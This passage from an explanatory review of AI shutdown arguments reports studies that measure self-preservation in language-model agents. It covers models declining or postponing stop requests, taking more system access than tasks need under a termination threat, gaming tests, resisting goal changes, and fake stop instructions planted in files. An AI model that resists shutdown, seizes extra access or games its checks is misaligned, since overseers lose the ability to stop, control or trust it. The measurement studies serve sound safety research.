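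Turner repeats an example from other critics of counting arguments, in which a network learns four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Because there are 19,999 possible sums, a function chosen at random from those that fit the 992 examples would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting any other problem right. Yet trained networks generalise to problems they have not seen. Whether a function fits the data is therefore a very poor guide to whether training will produce it. Turner suggests that a better argument would estimate how much of the space of network parameters leads to each behaviour, which he considers much harder than counting functions.

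The addition example undermines the assumption of equal likelihood, but it does not show that trained agents accept shutdown. We can easily check whether a network has learned addition, because every problem has one right answer and the training examples all point to it. In CoinRun, the training examples fit two goals equally well. Turner does not claim to have shown that AI systems will be safe. He now thinks it slightly more likely than he did in 2022 that a system could come to pursue reward directly, because language models have read about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, and training could strengthen the thoughts about reward they already have. He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce this by itself.

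### What current models do when told to stop

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) observed trained systems directly in *ShutdownMod*. They cut off recordings of AI agents at work, inserted a request to stop, and recorded how a language model continued. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers' conversations with coding agents). They tested seven models with six wordings of the request at ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests.

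A request to stop might come from someone impersonating the operator, so Biyani and colleagues let the models check a digital signature before deciding. They counted a response as compliant only if the model chose to terminate, not if it postponed, refused or carried on with the task. The last column below comes from a smaller set of runs, with 300 responses per model, in which the request was plain text that the model could not verify.

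| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench, no signature check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0% | 23.0% |

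Across all seven models, the non-compliance rate was 0.8 per cent on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. The rate also depended on the wording. On SWE-chat, the models failed to comply with 2.7 per cent of direct requests to stop but only 0.3 per cent of notices that the task had been cancelled. Qwen failed to comply with 18.2 per cent of direct requests.

Some of this looks like what a task-focused goal would produce. About a quarter of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, and 22 per cent of those on Terminal-Bench, put the task ahead of the request. On SWE-chat, 61 per cent of non-compliant responses came after the model had verified the signature. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3 per cent early in the recordings to 1.2 per cent near the end, where more responses mentioned that the work was nearly finished.

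Other cases have little to do with wanting to continue. On Terminal-Bench, the most common stated reason was that the request looked suspicious, and most of those responses came from Qwen, which rarely used the signature check. In nearly a fifth of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing. Caution also partly explains the high figures in the last column. When Biyani and colleagues planted fake stop requests in files that the models read during a task, Fable 5 stopped for one of the 32 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 26.

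### Taking more than the task needs

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, looked for resource-seeking and self-preservation together. They made seven language models the administrators of an isolated Linux computer and gave them a total of 2,800 ordinary maintenance, configuration and security tasks. Each run had ten tasks in a single conversation, so a model could remember earlier failures and prepare for later tasks. Every task could be done with limited access, but taking more offered some apparent advantage.

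In some of the study's four conditions, the instructions warned the model that it would be terminated if fewer than 70 per cent of its tests passed, which gave it a reason to protect itself. Language models acting as judges read the model's commands and stated reasoning and flagged anything beyond what the task required. The judges flagged too much, so Azarm and colleagues corrected the rates using a human-labelled sample. The corrected estimates of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5 per cent per model. When the instructions explicitly called for power-seeking, the judges detected it every time, so the low rates are probably not because the judges could not recognise it. Gaming the tests and resisting changes to a goal were more common.

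This benchmark measures something narrower than the theorems describe, because Azarm and colleagues count only what exceeds the needs of the task. In the theorems, an agent keeps its options open because its goal requires it, but a model that took extra access because its task needed it would not appear in these figures.

### Why a rate is not an optimality probability

An optimality probability describes a single decision across many possible goals, whereas a non-compliance rate describes how one model behaves as the task, wording and moment vary. If the model has a goal, it has only one, and in any given situation avoiding shutdown is either optimal for that goal or not. Qwen's 11.7 per cent is therefore not an estimate of the share of possible goals that favour carrying on. Seven models are far too few to represent a distribution over goals, particularly when their developers train them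 in similar ways.

The measured rate of shutdown avoidance also depends on how well behaviour matches the goal. Suppose avoiding shutdown would be optimal for every possible goal, but training has made agents comply 99 times in 100 regardless. The optimality probability of avoidance is then 1, but the measured rate is 1 per cent. An agent whose goal always favours stopping, but which misreads one request in ten, avoids shutdown 10 per cent of the time. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) has a small language model choose between continuing and stopping in invented scenarios. It also distinguishes behaviour from goals, since a preference for continuing in those scenarios does not demonstrate a self-preservation objective.

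Being asked to shut down also differs from having the option to, which is all the agent has in the shutdown theorem. Thorstad points out that a request gives an agent new information, since people may have seen a danger that it has missed. An agent that cares about their wishes may then prefer to stop, even if it would have carried on had nobody asked. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat what it has found in the street but drops it when told to.

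The measurements can still test the assumption that connects the theorem to real systems. If each model's goals were drawn with equal probability from all those compatible with its training, and stop requests were new to the models, at least half of them should avoid shutdown when continuing offers even one lasting alternative. With a signature to check, no model exceeded 12 per cent on any of the three collections. This is evidence against using that assumption to predict how current language models respond when told to stop. It is much weaker evidence about situations that are new to the agent, because developers train these models extensively to follow instructions, and an instruction to stop work is a familiar kind of instruction.
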